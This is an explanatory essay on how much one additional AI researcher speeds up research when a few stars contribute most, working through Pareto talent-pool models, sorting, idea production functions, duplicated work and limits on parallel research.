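# The value of one more AI researcher when a few researchers contribute most

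## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In many sciences, a small share of researchers produces a large share of the results. Employers in artificial intelligence (AI) behave as if the same were true of their field. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, roughly estimates that the stars at the leading companies earn more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn, and that those colleagues earn around a million dollars a year. If progress does depend on so few people, it is unclear what a field gains by hiring everyone else. Economists call the next unit of anything "marginal", so the marginal researcher is the next person who would join a field or a laboratory. That person's value is how much their joining speeds up research.

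If a laboratory of 1,000 researchers hires 1,000 more of ordinary ability, how much sooner will its next important advance come? If every researcher contributed equally and nobody slowed anyone else down, an advance that would have taken twelve months would take six. If ten people did nearly all the important work and the new hires could not help them, it would still take about twelve months. It could take longer if the ten lost research time to meetings with the new hires.

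Growth on this scale is common in the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew more than fivefold, from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to a stock-market filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people by the end of 2026, according to two unnamed Financial Times sources cited in Mint's *AI boom?*. These figures count all staff, including salespeople, so they give only an upper limit on the number of researchers who joined.

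### Two opposed answers

The dispute is older than AI. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset held that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". The Spectator (1972) quoted the passage and called the idea "entirely fallacious", prompted by *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), a study of physicists by Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole that traced whose work later papers cited. The Coles found that a relatively small number of physicists had produced the work on which later discoveries built, and that even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent physicists.

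*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) treats the two positions as rival hypotheses. According to the Ortega hypothesis, top research depends on the work of a large number of middling researchers. According to the Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about the shoulders of giants, top researchers build mostly on the work of other top researchers. Citations can test only part of this, because they credit papers but seldom credit help such as fixing equipment. Critics have also attacked both the data and the assumptions of citation tests.

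Epoch AI illustrates the Newton side with an example from AI. A laboratory has enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" one from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all end up with the same two insights. On this view, a laboratory cannot replace a star with many very good researchers, even if the star's advantage is small.

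The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that very good researchers all learn from the same two experiments. If they noticed different things, so that each learned from two of the ten experiments at random, a pair of them would collect 3.6 distinct insights on average, more than the star's three. How much ordinary researchers repeat one another therefore matters as much as how much better the best ones are.

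Growth economists have long argued that the number of researchers matters. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, for which he later won a Nobel Prize, economies grow as fast as they find new ideas, which depends on how many researchers there are and how effective they are. Adding researchers also raises the chance that one of them makes a breakthrough, and the extra people can take over routine work from those most likely to make one. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* retells Romer's argument but also points out that rich economies have added a great many researchers over recent decades, while productivity growth has been weak by historical standards.

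Few people hold either position in its pure form. *Voices of Innovation*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the role of leading AI researchers "paramount" but says they are not the only talent that drives the field. That is surely right, but it leaves open how much each additional person adds.

### What AI researchers do

An AI researcher thinks of a change to how a system learns or works, writes the code for it, and runs an experiment to see whether it helps. The experiment usually involves training or testing a model on specialised chips, and even rich laboratories have fewer chips than their staff could use.

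*You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how people learn from experience, divides research output into three factors: how many experiments people run, how much general insight they draw from each result, and how well they choose what to try. Extra staff can run more experiments, at least until all the chips are in use, but it is less obvious that they can improve the choice of what to try.

Researchers call the skill of choosing well "research taste". *TastyBench*, a proposed measure of this skill in AI models, defines it as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. For example, a researcher with good taste, given ten plausible ways to make training cheaper, picks the two that deserve a month of computing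 time. People acquire this skill slowly. According to *My Research Process*, a guide to the craft, researchers can discover flaws in an experiment's design within hours or days, but it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good, so a learner gets few lessons a year. A laboratory that doubles its staff in one year should therefore not expect the new researchers to have caught up with their colleagues by the next year.

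AI models also do part of the work now. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, by the company's own count, reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic used that figure to attract investors, and the models' share of research may be different. Still, where models write most of the code, a newcomer who brings only programming skill probably adds less than before. A newcomer with sound judgement may add more, since they can now test ideas without a team of programmers. Epoch AI expects the largest gains to go to people with deep intuitions and long experience of managing research.

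AI systems improve because companies train them on more hardware and because researchers find better methods. The question about the marginal researcher concerns methods, so "progress" here means how fast a field finds ways to make a system do more, or do the same with less computing power. An "advance" is one such method that makes a substantial difference. In practice, the two sources of improvement are hard to separate because companies buy chips while they hire. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that spending on computing power grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a company's models improve during such a year, its new staff may have contributed much of the improvement or very little.

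### Heavy tails, means and medians

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are common enough that a few cases make up much of the total. *My notes on searching for outliers* contrasts income with height. The median person in the world lives on about $2,500 a year and the top 1% on $45,000, nearly twenty times as much, while the tallest people are only a few feet taller than average.

Heavy tails vary in degree, though the label "heavy-tailed" suggests a yes-or-no property. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on performance at work, Daniel and Todd recommend asking what share of the total comes from the top 1%. That share ranged from 4% to over 80% in the fields where they found heavy tails. It was 3 to 3.7% in simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier, so the mildest heavy tail hardly differs from no heavy tail. The most extreme case was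 a sample of company founders from Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, in which about 1% of the founders held 80% of the equity value, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's shorter account of the same review.

In a heavy-tailed group, the mean is well above the median. Suppose nine researchers each have one useful idea a year and a tenth has 41. The mean is five ideas, but the median, the value for the person in the middle, is one. Nobody has five ideas a year, so a manager who expects five from each recruit may be badly wrong.

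Whether the manager is wrong depends on what "ordinary" means in the opening case. Suppose the original 1,000 researchers produce 1,000 units of useful work a year, and the newcomers are already known to fall below the top 1%, similar to the 990 staff researchers who do.

- If the top 1% produces 10% of the total, the other 990 average about 0.91 units each. The newcomers raise output by 91%, and the advance due in twelve months comes in a little over six.
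- If the top 1% produces 80%, the other 990 average about 0.2 units. The newcomers raise output by 20%, and the advance comes in about ten months.

If the laboratory draws its newcomers at random from people like those it already has, about ten of them will belong to the top 1%, and expected output doubles however heavy the tail is. On average, a random recruit contributes the mean output, while a recruit known to be typical contributes roughly the median. One participant in the discussion of Daniel and Todd's review warned that a selection method that weeds out poor candidates but favours typical ones can therefore do worse than a lottery among all applicants.

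All of this assumes that the exceptional people differ from the rest in some lasting way, but they may just have been lucky. Lottery winnings have a very heavy tail, as 80,000 Hours observes, even though every ticket has the same chance beforehand. If luck produced the whole tail in AI research, nobody could tell in advance that a newcomer would be ordinary, and the second thousand researchers would be as likely to include top contributors as the first. Unequal results would then be no argument against hiring. Todd guesses that luck explains part of the inequality and that predictable differences remain large in some fields, most clearly in science.

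Pay is a poor measure of those differences. Epoch AI cites the "superstar effect", a term from the economist Sherwin Rosen. When one person's work reaches a huge market and quantity cannot replace quality, a slight edge in ability earns a much larger income. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. A single improvement to ChatGPT reaches almost a billion users, so a company could rationally pay a researcher twice as good as the median far more than twice the salary. Rivalry between companies and the trade secrets that recruits bring from competitors raise pay further.

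### Four ways a newcomer changes the pace

The sums above include only what newcomers produce themselves, meaning the ideas and experiments that the laboratory would otherwise have lacked. For example, a newcomer who finds a result in March that a colleague would have found in April brings that result forward by one month.

A new recruit might also turn out to be exceptional. This chance may make up most of the expected value of a random recruit, but it is close to zero for someone whose limits are already clear. The laboratory also benefits only after some time, since it must notice the person's ability and give them enough computing power to make a difference.

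Ordinary researchers may contribute more by helping other people than through their own findings. An engineer who keeps training runs from crashing can save a star colleague several days a month. Researchers can also help through published work. A participant in the discussion of Daniel and Todd's review argued that if a funder backs a scientist who isn't the best, the work is probably not much worse, and the best scientist ends up using it anyway. Such help is worth most when the star's time is scarce, because freeing up that time changes little if the star is waiting for chips.

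Adding researchers also has drawbacks. Newcomers repeat work that others have done or are doing, take up the time of the people who train and coordinate them, and use the same hardware. If the laboratory of 1,000 doubles its staff and buys no more chips, each researcher's share of computing power halves, including the stars' shares, unless managers ration it by merit.

The value of the marginal researcher is the sum of these effects, and it can differ greatly from the average researcher's output. Suppose that 1,000 people make 100 useful findings a year, or 0.1 each. If one more person raises the total to 100.02, the marginal researcher is worth 0.02 findings a year, a fifth of the average. If the extra person causes more confusion than they help, their marginal value is negative, even in a laboratory with a high average.

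### Who is left to hire

New researchers come from a talent pool, which is everyone who could do the research if they had the training and the chance. Headcount is the number of people doing it. For example, a gifted mathematician at a hedge fund is in AI's talent pool but not in its headcount.

A reader of Daniel and Todd's review applied the question to AI in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose that the rate at which people have ideas is very heavy-tailed across everyone who could do AI research, and that those with the highest rates would have worked on AI even before funding began to grow. New money then brings in people who have fewer ideas, so the flow of ideas grows more slowly than the headcount. The reader set aside the possibility that the same money makes the early researchers more productive.

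The argument depends on both suppositions. If the tail were heavy but the order of entry had nothing to do with ability, the next thousand entrants would include as many exceptional people as the last thousand. The reader doubted that the tail was extreme, and guessed that the top 1% might contribute perhaps 10% of all ideas. The reader also expected growth to bring in many people who would end up in the top tenth, and tentatively suggested that each doubling of the field might replace 2% of that group. This guess is more pessimistic than it sounds, because newcomers would fill half the places in the top tenth after every doubling if entry were unrelated to ability.

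Someone replied that it might be more useful to compare total hours of research with total output over time. They added that output per hour had fallen in the fields where economists had measured it, including computer chips. The reader accepted the method but doubted that the findings from those fields applied to AI, because chip designers face physical limits within one narrow technology, while AI might offer many more routes to something new. The reader proposed to check this by counting how many different institutions produced the papers that set records on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Records from many institutions would suggest that people can still enter the field and have very good ideas.

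## Models of a talent pool with a heavy tail

The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had to guess how heavy the tail of ability is and how closely the order in which people enter the field follows their ability (economists call this "sorting"). A small model can show how much each guess matters.

Economists usually model a heavy tail with the Pareto distribution. If the least productive person produces m units a year, the share of people who produce more than x units is (m/x)^α, where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. A lower α makes very large outputs more common, so a few people account for more of the total. With m = 1 and α = 2, one person in a hundred produces more than 10 units and one in ten thousand produces more than 100.

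At α = 2 the top 1% produce 10% of the total, which was the forum reader's guess for AI. They produce about 22% at α = 1.5 and 5% at α = 3. An 80% share, like that of Y Combinator's most successful founders, requires an α of about 1.05. All of these distributions are heavy-tailed by the definition in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025), because the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than an exponential curve. In the same paper, the narrower term "fat-tailed" covers only exponents below 2.

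### Newcomers drawn at random

If researchers' contributions add up, the expected contribution of a newcomer drawn at random is the mean, so a heavy tail alone does not make the marginal researcher worth little. For a Pareto distribution, the mean is α/(α−1) times the minimum. At α = 2 and a minimum of 1, the mean is 2 and the median is 1.41. Three in four recruits produce less than the mean, so a small laboratory may wait a long time for a recruit who makes up the difference.

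The argument fails if α is 1 or less, because the distribution then has no finite mean. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), an essay on what complexity theory implies for research policy, reports that the largest financial returns from innovation are compatible with an exponent below 1, although the data depart from the formula at small returns. If the exponent is that low, the average return on past projects does not reliably predict the return on the next one, since the average keeps jumping as new cases arrive. The typical total also grows faster than the number of draws. At α = 0.8, twice as many random draws give about 2.4 times the typical total. But these returns are financial, and a large market inflates them just as it inflates the pay of stars, so they are weak evidence about how unequal researchers are.

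### When the best enter first

The opposite assumption is perfect sorting. The talent pool contains N people, and the field hires the best k of them. The person at rank i has a share i/N of the pool at or above their level, so by the Pareto formula they produce about m × (N/i)^(1/α). Adding this up from rank 1 to rank k gives, approximately, the field's total output:

m × α/(α−1) × N^(1/α) × k^(1−1/α)

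The last person hired produces m × (N/k)^(1/α), which is 1 − 1/α times the average output of the k people hired.

If a field employs the 1,000 most able people in a pool of 100,000, with a minimum ability of 1 and α = 2, its members produce an average of 20 units each and the least able produces 10. The next 1,000 people hired in order of ability average about 8.3 units. Hiring them raises total output from 20,000 to about 28,300 units, a factor of 1.41, while average ability falls from 20 to about 14. Economists call headcount multiplied by average ability "effective research labour". The fall in average ability is "quality dilution".

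| Tail exponent | Marginal hire's output as a share of the average | Doubling headcount multiplies output by | Doubling the pool multiplies output by | An advance due in 12 months, after headcount doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 9.5 months |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 8.5 months |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 7.6 months |

At α = 2, the staff are exactly as unequal as in the laboratory of 1,000 whose typical newcomers raised output by 91%. Here the newcomers raise it by only 41%, because under perfect sorting each of them is less productive than everyone already there.

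The exponents on N and k add up to one, so if the pool and the headcount both double, output doubles and average ability stays the same. Quality dilution therefore depends on the share of the pool that a field has hired, and growth in headcount alone is a poor measure of it. A field may double in size without losing quality if universities in more countries start to teach the subject, because the pool grows too.

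As the tail gets heavier, output depends more on the size of the talent pool relative to the number of jobs. At α = 1.5, doubling the pool while keeping the number of jobs fixed adds more than twice as much output as doubling the number of jobs. The growth economist Charles Jones describes one way to enlarge the pool as "finding new Einsteins". In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors.

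Whether to hire the marginal researcher depends on what they produce and what they cost, not on how they compare with the top researchers. In the example with α = 2, the last of the 1,000 people hired produces half as much as the average colleague but seven times as much as the median person in the pool. With α = 1.5, the same person produces only a third of the colleagues' average but about 14 times the pool's median. A heavier tail therefore lowers the marginal researcher's output relative to the average colleague while raising it relative to the pool's median.

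*Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2012) applies the same reasoning to the loss of innovators. In its model, people choose between ordinary work and innovation, ability follows a Pareto distribution, and total innovation is the sum of each innovator's inventions. A higher tax on capital income drives out the least able innovators first. Since the marginal innovator is "much less productive than the average innovator", growth hardly changes until taxes are high enough to drive out the best. By the formula above, losing the least able half of all innovators would cut output by 29% at α = 2 and by 21% at α = 1.5, whereas losing a random half would cut it by 50%.

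Jaimovich and Rebelo wanted to explain why countries' tax rates show no robust relation to their growth rates, and why growth nevertheless suffered badly in countries that almost abolished the rewards for innovation, such as China under Mao. Their model fits both observations, but this is only modest support for sorted entry. They acknowledge that three older growth models without sorting also explain the lack of a robust relation between taxes and growth. Those older models can't, however, explain why growth collapsed where the rewards for innovation almost disappeared.

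### When sorting is imperfect

No employer can rank 100,000 people correctly. To see the effect of ranking errors, suppose that each person's output is the product of a part that employers can see and a part that they can't. The visible part follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 4. The hidden part equals 1 for half of the people and is drawn independently from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 for the other half. The product follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, so ability in the pool has the same distribution as before.

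If the field hires by the visible part of talent, doubling the headcount multiplies output by 1.68, compared with 1.41 under perfect sorting and 2 under random entry. The last person hired is expected to produce three quarters of the average, rather than half as under perfect sorting.

The last researcher hired now produces about three quarters as much as the average member of the field, up from half, because hiring is worse. The average has fallen from 20 units to 6.3, and the last hire's output from 10 to 4.7. Selection errors leave many of the best people outside the field, so the next thousand recruits look almost as good as the last thousand. If a laboratory's newcomers perform about as well as its existing staff, it may have many good candidates left to hire, or it may just be bad at choosing. How accurately anyone can pick exceptional researchers in advance is an empirical question.

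### When only the best result counts

The models so far assume that researchers' contributions add up. That assumption suits work in which many small improvements accumulate, such as a series of changes that each make training a little cheaper, but not a search for the best way to do one thing. If twenty researchers each design a method for the same step in training and the laboratory can use only one, it adopts the best. The value of their work is then the maximum of the individual contributions rather than the sum, so a newcomer helps only by producing a better design than everyone else.

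Suppose first that each researcher contributes one result, whose value is drawn at random. If the values follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, the expected best result is about 17.7 among 100 researchers and 56 among 1,000. If they follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height, the same tenfold increase in researchers raises the expected best result only from 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top score would rise from about 138 to 149.

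The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, lies between the two. Its tail is heavy but thins out faster than a Pareto tail. If the logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the median of the best result among 100 researchers is about 12, the same as for the Pareto distribution. Among 1,000 researchers, it is 24 for the lognormal and 38 for the Pareto, and among 10,000 it is 45 for the lognormal and 120 for the Pareto. These figures are medians because rare extreme cases pull up the expected value. Someone with records of only 100 researchers might find it very hard to tell which distribution the records came from, yet the choice changes the forecast of the best result in a field of 10,000 by a factor of more than two.

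If a newcomer joins 1,000 people and everyone draws at random from the same distribution, the newcomer has a 1 in 1,001 chance of producing the best result, however heavy the tail. The tail affects how much a winning newcomer improves on the current best. *Innovation as a search process*, a draft section of a textbook on growth, shows that when a Pareto draw beats the current best, it does so by an average proportion of 1/(α−1), however good the current best is. The average margin is 100% at α = 2 and 50% at α = 3. With a normal distribution, the margin shrinks as the current best rises.

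A heavier tail lowers the gain from a larger headcount if the best researchers enter first and their results add up, but raises it if researchers enter at random and only the best result counts. In the second case, doubling the headcount multiplies the expected best result by 1.26 at α = 3 and by 1.59 at α = 1.5, where the tail is heavier. This gain is still smaller than if the random entrants' results added up. At α = 2, the 1,001st researcher raises the expected best result by 0.05%, but would raise the expected sum by 0.1%.

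If the best researchers enter first and only the best result counts, one more researcher adds nothing. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) uses a growth model of this kind. The ablest people become entrepreneurs, each improves the technology in proportion to their ability, and in the next period everyone copies the best version. The ablest entrepreneur therefore sets the economy's growth rate. Adding a thousand less able entrepreneurs would leave growth unchanged, but growth would slow if the ablest person took up work that only redistributes wealth, such as tax collection in eighteenth-century France.

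This extreme result depends on the strong assumptions that copying is free and complete and that ability has only one dimension, as Murphy and colleagues point out. Research problems differ, and the person ranked 1,001st overall may be the best in the world at one of them, so sorting by general ability doesn't guarantee that the best person for each problem is already in the field.

### Growth models in which ideas are the draws

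Two well-known growth models also count only the best result, but in them the random draws are ideas. Researchers are all alike, and their results differ because of luck. A newcomer is as good as anyone already there, so there is no quality dilution, and the value of adding one depends on how hard it has become to improve on existing knowledge.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant over forty years while employment in industrial research had risen sharply. The argument is easiest to follow in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994).

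Each researcher has ideas at a constant rate. An idea is a way of making some product, its quality is random, and it is patented only if it is better than every earlier idea for that product. The tenth idea has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of patents is about 7.5 after 1,000 ideas and only about 8.2 after 2,000. To keep patents coming at a steady rate, the number of researchers must grow by a steady percentage. So far the argument holds for any smooth distribution of quality.

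Kortum uses the Pareto distribution to explain why productivity keeps growing. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows at a constant percentage, the average patent must improve on the previous best by a constant percentage. Only draws from a Pareto distribution have this property. Productivity then rises with the total number of ideas ever drawn, raised to the power 1/α, where α describes the distribution of ideas and not how unequal people are. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of this power are generally below 0.1, which implies an α above 10. Doubling all the research ever done would then raise productivity by about 7% at most.

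Doubling the number of researchers still has a large immediate effect in this model. With twice as many ideas tested against the same record, the expected wait for the next improvement falls by half, for example from twelve months to six. But the record then rises sooner, further improvements become harder to find, and growth eventually returns to its old rate at a somewhat higher level of productivity. One more researcher can therefore matter much more in a forecast of the next advance than in a forecast of the level of technology in twenty years.

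The fading depends on researchers always drawing from the same distribution. Kortum's 1994 version assumes this for simplicity, so past discoveries have no effect on the quality of new ideas. *Innovation as a search process* analyses the alternative, in which each advance shifts the whole distribution upwards because researchers learn to look in more promising places. If the distribution keeps pace with the best existing technology, a constant number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate. In AI, each new method might similarly reveal several others of comparable value.

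Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, questions why ideas should follow a Pareto distribution. He treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten ingredients make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. With that many draws, a thin tail is enough for steady growth. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to the number of ingredients. Doubling the ingredients then doubles the quality of the best recipe, compared with multiplying it by about 1.41 under a normal distribution.

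Jones's main theorem covers any continuous distribution. If K recipes are already known, the chance that one more beats them all is roughly 1/K, which lets him calculate how fast the best recipe improves for a given tail. Only some tails give steady growth. If the number of ingredients rises by a constant percentage each year, growth accelerates without limit with a lognormal tail and slows toward zero with the much thinner Gompertz tail, which demographers use for life expectancy.

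In the simplest form of the model, each researcher works through a fixed number of new ingredients a year. With an exponential tail, the best recipe therefore improves in proportion to all the research done so far, although no single idea is much better than the one before it. Extra researchers add far more than they do in Kortum's model, where the tail is heavier. Their contribution depends on both the number of possibilities they open up and the shape of the tail.

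One objection is that nobody can evaluate a million combinations, let alone the numbers that follow. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can reject bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. That is plausible, but the researchers in his model all do this equally well. Seeing which combinations are worth trying is close to what AI researchers mean by research taste. If a few people are much better at it than others, researchers are no longer interchangeable, and it matters again who enters first.

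The two models imply different trends in patents. In Kortum's, new ideas are large improvements, so a constant number each year is enough to sustain growth. In Jones's, they are small, so the number must keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model requires. By 2019, however, the United States was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this increase would have raised economic growth eightfold, but no such rise occurred.

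Part of the disagreement is about which patents to count. Kortum left out those by foreign inventors, and acknowledged in 1994 that including them would have shown a clear upward trend. Jones argues that a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. He also concedes that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents. He therefore uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified by how novel their text was and how similar it was to later inventions. The number of these patents rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, though it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980.

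The patent data favour thin-tailed ideas, but not decisively. In Jones's model, thin tails imply that productivity differences between firms should shrink away over time, and he accepts that explaining why they persist would take a further theory. Researchers could also be very unequal even if ideas are thin-tailed, if some people draw ideas far more often or from a better distribution.

### Which assumption drives which answer

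The table shows how much doubling the headcount multiplies expected output when people differ in ability, for tail exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | Results add up | Only the best result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random entry | 2, 2, 2 | 1.59, 1.41, 1.26 |
| Perfectly sorted entry | 1.26, 1.41, 1.59 | 1, 1, 1 |

The weight of the tail therefore doesn't determine the value of the marginal researcher on its own. It has no effect in two of the four cases. In the other two, a heavier tail raises the value in one and lowers it in the other. At α = 2, doubling the staff multiplies output by 1.41 under both sorted entry with additive results and random entry with a single winner, so a 41% rise in output would not show which of these two cases applied.

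Different hiring policies suit the two cases. If the best enter first and results add up, the field gains most from enlarging the pool by training people who would otherwise not have had the chance. If entry is random and only the best result counts, the field gains from making many different attempts, though it should expect most of them to fail. Epoch AI's example of the star and the very good researchers comes close to the case in which extra people add nothing. A laboratory whose researchers each make a separate part of the system slightly cheaper to run is closer to the cases in which results add up.

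## Models of duplicated work, limited computing power and division of labour

Models of a talent pool leave out how researchers hinder and help one another. These interactions would affect the value of the marginal researcher even if everyone had the same ability.

### The idea production function

Growth economists usually fold the losses from crowding into one exponent of an "idea production function":

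rate of discovery = L^λ × A^φ

In this model, L is research labour and A is existing knowledge. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a version of the model to AI companies, where A is the quality of a company's algorithms. The duplication exponent λ (lambda) equals 1 if doubling the labour doubles the rate of discovery, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The knowledge exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a constant staff improves its algorithms by a constant percentage each year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks over time because ideas become harder to find.

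Doubling the labour multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ. With mild duplication, say λ = 0.75, the factor is 1.68, and an advance that would have taken twelve months takes about seven. With strong duplication, say λ = 0.4, the factor is 1.32 and the same advance takes about nine months. One more researcher adds λ times the average researcher's contribution. If 1,000 people make 100 findings a year and λ is 0.4, the next person adds 0.04 findings a year rather than the average of 0.1.

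The evidence for any particular value of λ is weak. Economists usually have only a record of how fast research effort and its results grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when progress is steady, such a record can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/(1−φ). Growth in effort speeds progress while the growing difficulty of ideas slows it, and the record shows only that the two effects balance.

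In a rough calibration for AI, Cunningham and colleagues set this ratio at about 1. That value fits both a λ of 0.75 with a φ of 0.25 and a λ of 0.4 with a φ of 0.6. Both pairs imply that permanently doubling research effort eventually doubles the quality of the algorithms compared with the old trend, but at different speeds. If quality was tripling every year, the laboratory would be 54% ahead of the old trend after one year with the first pair and 31% ahead with the second. A forecaster who cares about the next year therefore needs a separate estimate of λ, because the ratio doesn't determine it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) lists diminishing returns to parallel labour among its model's parameter assumptions.

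Estimates based on headcount also mix duplication with quality dilution. Suppose the true λ is 0.8 and the best researchers enter first from a pool with a tail exponent of 2. Doubling the headcount then raises effective research labour by a factor of only 1.41, and the rate of discovery by 1.32. An economist using headcount would infer a λ of 0.4 and attribute the whole loss to duplication, although most of it came from the newcomers' lower ability.

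### Keeping up with colleagues

A theory of how the losses arise can suggest a value for λ. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models N equally able researchers who climb a ladder of knowledge. Each acts at random moments, once per period on average. Each action is either an innovation, which takes the researcher one rung higher, or an assimilation, in which they learn what a more advanced colleague already knows.

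In the more favourable version, everyone knows who is ahead. Researchers at the top innovate and the others catch up. Just after a discovery, only one person is at the top, so the next action is almost certainly someone else catching up. As more people reach the top, the next action is more likely to be a discovery by one of them. With 1,000 researchers, a discovery takes about 40 actions on average, 39 of them spent on catching up. With 2,000 researchers, it takes about 56 actions, but the community gets through them twice as fast. Progress with N researchers is approximately √(2N/π) rungs per period, which is about 25 for 1,000 researchers and 36 for 2,000.

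In this version λ is therefore one half, and the marginal researcher is worth half as much as the average one. The whole loss comes from the time researchers need to learn what their colleagues have found, since nobody repeats an experiment or runs short of chips.

Progress is much slower if researchers don't know who is ahead, or even how advanced they are themselves. They then divide their actions at random between innovating and learning from a randomly chosen colleague. If they spend half their actions on each, two researchers climb 0.72 rungs per period and no community, however large, climbs more than 1.36, so beyond a certain size extra people add almost nothing. In simulations, larger communities also did best when their members spent more of their time learning and less innovating.

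Nunn and colleagues connect their result to "Price's law", a claim that half of a field's output comes from a group whose size is the square root of the number of contributors. In the favourable version, the group at the top just before each discovery contains about √N researchers, so a small minority might write most of the important papers at any given time. But its members are no abler than anyone else and are in it by luck.

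The square-root relationship between progress and the number of researchers assumes that everyone climbs the same ladder. Nunn and colleagues suspect that knowledge branches like a tree. If 1,000 researchers split into ten groups of 100 on separate branches, each group climbs about 8 rungs per period and together they climb 80, compared with 25 on a single ladder. Whether splitting up is better depends on how much the branches are worth. Chu and Evans's finding that large fields progress more slowly per person is consistent with the model, but also with several other explanations.

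### Finding the same ideas

Researchers can also lose time by discovering the same thing independently. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare ideas to apples on a tree. Each picker searches at random, so the chance of finding a new apple is proportional to the number left. If ten researchers find half of the ideas in a year, a second ten would add a quarter of the total and a third ten an eighth.

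The number of new ideas that each extra researcher adds falls very fast. But suppose the unpicked apples stand for waste in how a laboratory trains its models, so that the cost of training is proportional to the number left. Ten researchers then cut a cost of $100 million to $50 million, twenty cut it to $25 million and thirty to $12.5 million. Every extra ten researchers halve the cost, so returns do not diminish in proportional terms. AI researchers usually measure efficiency in multiples, so the model gives less reason for pessimism about extra staff than it first appears to.

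Cunningham and Shetty built the model to describe AI agents, which in their account can reach only the lower apples. The same arithmetic applies to people if some ideas are beyond ordinary researchers. Suppose that a star could find any of 100 ideas and an ordinary researcher only 60, and that each finds half of the ideas within their reach in a year. The star finds 50 and an ordinary researcher 30. Three ordinary researchers find about 53, slightly more than the star, but no number of them can find more than 60, while two stars find 75.

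An ordinary researcher who joins the star adds 15 new ideas, half of what they would have found alone, because the star finds the rest anyway. The next one adds 7.5. These figures apply if the star keeps searching the whole tree. If the star left the lower branches to colleagues, their ideas would overlap less, and Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real people can direct their attention, which the pickers in their model can't do.

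They also describe a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the deepest contributions, a new training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21%. But a bundle of already known techniques gave a 32% speedup, and a tool imported from another project gave a 30% speedup. This suggests that competent people can make some of the largest gains by keeping track of what others have found, though it doesn't show that progress is possible without deep ideas, since somebody had to invent those techniques first.

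### Limits to working in parallel

A formula with a constant λ allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. To make discoveries ten times as fast, a field needs about 22 times the labour at λ = 0.75 and 316 times at λ = 0.4. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the formula must fail at some point. In his example, even every engineer in the world working together couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

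Two limits matter most in how much extra researchers can speed up AI research. The first is that experiments take time, and some can't start until others have finished. A method that needs ten three-week experiments in sequence takes thirty weeks whether the laboratory employs a hundred people or ten thousand. The second is coordination, since researchers have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. Better tools ease both limits. For example, faster chips shorten each experiment, and a good simulator lets engineers test several changes at once.

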